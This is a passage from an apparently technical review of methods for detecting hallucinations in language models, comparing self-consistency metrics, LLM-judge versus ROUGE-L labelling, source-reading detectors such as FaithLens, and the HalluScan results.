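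Rewording a question sometimes produces a right answer that repeated sampling doesn't, as in SAC3's example of the prime number 3691. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used this effect to sort the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. They asked each question in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If any combination gave a right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt, they call it a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change arbitrarily, so "persistent error" is a clearer name here.

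A persistent error need not be self-consistent, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time. This may be why seven uncertainty-based detectors missed persistent errors about as often as semantic illusions (34% and 36%). When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, persistent errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, because the model now expressed doubt about most of these questions at least once. The detectors missed 50% of the few persistent errors that remained, although individual detectors varied widely.

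Semantic illusions were far more common, at 64% of errors, and the detectors still missed 36% of them. On these figures, a different wording, instruction or sampling setting could have exposed about two thirds of the errors that escaped detection. That supports using reworded questions, at least for small models.

These two studies used models that answer without extended reasoning. No one seems to have published comparable rates for the reasoning models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who tested 12 models, including two trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.50 and 0.53 for these two on TruthfulQA, slightly below its average of 0.54 for all 12. Reasoning did not make the method more useful in that test, but the test did not measure how often such models repeat an error.

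### What counts as a wrong answer

A detector's score also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* scores the same detectors against labels from ROUGE-L and labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. The judge agreed with people much better than ROUGE-L did. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three sets of questions. EigenScore measures how widely the internal states of several samples spread, and eRank estimates how many independent directions a model's internal states vary in.

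| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

The ranking changes with better labels. Semantic entropy ranks third for Llama and second for Mistral with ROUGE-L labels, but first for both with the judge's labels. The largest drop in score is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to search queries. This drop is 31% of the original score, though the study reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

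Much of the discrepancy comes from answer length. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, and Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the 0.3 threshold. A detector that mostly measures length will therefore agree with these labels for the wrong reason. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the AUROC on the search queries from 0.852 to 0.964.

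Wrong answers do tend to be longer, so length is a useful signal even with the judge's labels. In a version of the test where the models first saw five example answers, semantic entropy averaged 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral. The best length-based measure came within about 0.02 of it for both models. That measure was the variation in length between samples for Llama (0.751) and the average sample length for Mistral (0.713). A user couldn't have known which to choose, and variation in length scored only 0.610 for Mistral. The length of a single answer, which needs no further samples, scored 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Any test of a self-contrast metric should include these baselines, because a metric that barely beats them may not justify the extra computation needed to compare meanings.

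Other automatic metrics are not an easy solution, because on the same answers ROUGE-L agreed with the judge better than BERTScore, BLEU and two metrics designed to measure factual consistency did. Judges can be very reliable on ordinary short answers. Tan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label such answers, and a manual check of 300 found one disagreement.

Studies also treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, Tan and colleagues leave them out, and Kim and colleagues put questions on which a model expresses doubt in a separate category. The seven uncertainty-based detectors gave that category their highest scores, so counting refusals as errors can make such a detector look better than it is at finding confident mistakes. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination. Of these, 23 said the field should distinguish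 hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Human labels contain mistakes as well. Si and colleagues tested their detector on cleaned versions of two faithfulness benchmarks because 9.1% of the original items were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled. If 6.6% of the labels in a balanced set are wrong at random, even a perfect detector gets a measured AUROC of only 0.934, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 gets about 0.85. On such data, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between good detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

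Labels also matter for building detectors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in a theoretical setting, that reliable detection is possible with labelled examples of both right and wrong statements.

### Detectors that read the source

If a source document exists, a detector can compare the output with it directly. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to read a document and a claim, explain whether the document supports the claim, and give a verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the explanations for the training data. The researchers discarded an example if DeepSeek's verdict was wrong, if its explanation didn't make the right verdict more probable, or if the example didn't help the model with a varied set of other cases. This left 28,000 of the original 52,000 examples. A second stage of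 training rewarded right verdicts and explanations that led a copy of Llama without this training to the right verdict.

On 12 sets of claims and documents, FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 and the original Llama 56.3. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the sets and FaithLens on four, so the two are about equally good, but checking 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Both need only one verdict per claim, whereas the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT needs one for every sample.

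Si and colleagues' main comparison includes no self-contrast metric, but both kinds of detector have been tested on RAGTruth, a collection of expert-labelled answers written from retrieved passages. FaithLens scored 86.8. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.54, and most of the other detectors, including those that read internal states, also did little better than chance. The comparison is rough because the tests use different statistics and selections of items, and SelfCheckGPT was probably again checking text written by other models. I am cautious about the size of the gap, but a detector that reads the passages very likely has a real advantage here.

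*HalluScan* compares both kinds of detector on the same answers and gets a different ranking. After seeing the results, the study reversed the scores of three methods because they seemed inverted. The third column undoes this by subtracting the published figure from 1.

| Method | Extra outputs per answer | AUROC with original scores | AUROC as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 5 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
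| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| NLI with the context | 0 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| NLI with retrieved passages | 0 | 0.546 | 0.454 |
| Separate model as judge | not given | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.473 | 0.527 |

For NLI with retrieved passages, the reversal made the overall result worse. A user without labelled answers could not know which scores to reverse.

Self-consistency beats the methods that check answers against a source here, but this is weak evidence against such methods in general. The study describes only one of the three question sets as coming with passages that contain the answers, so the NLI model often had little source text to use. All the language models had to run on one small graphics card, so the judge was presumably weak too. It gave nearly the same score to every answer.

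To save money, the study also tried sending 40% of the answers to the NLI model and the rest to self-evaluation or self-consistency. This cut the average number of extra outputs from five to three, but the estimated AUROC was 0.634, about halfway between those of NLI and self-evaluation.

Even a detector that reads the source document can't show whether the model used it. Showing this requires a method that changes or removes the document, as ConSens does.

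### Where no source exists

One argument for self-comparison is that many outputs have no source to check them against. Alansari and Luqman credit these methods with finding logical and contextual inconsistencies without external evidence. Ermilova and colleagues write that in medicine the right answer can depend on the circumstances and change as standards evolve. FaithLens would be of no use for a question about a village that no available document mentions, but a model could still answer the question ten times and have its answers compared.

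This is a good reply to those who would check everything against documents, but it is less persuasive against other methods that need no source. In the HaluBench test by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, two kinds of trained probe averaged 0.88 over 12 models without generating more text, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. Some of that success may come from differences in wording, since a control that compares only wording scored 0.77 on the same set. The probes also need labelled answers and access to the model's internal states, and they transfer poorly. One trained on HaluBench scored 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets.

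The case for self-comparison is therefore strongest for users of closed services who have neither a source nor labelled answers. They still need a threshold to flag errors automatically, and one chosen on other data can fail badly. In *HalluScan*, thresholds from the two question sets with many hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.06 on the set with few, where flagging every answer would have given 0.05. Without labels, it is safer to use the scores only to decide which answers a person should check first.
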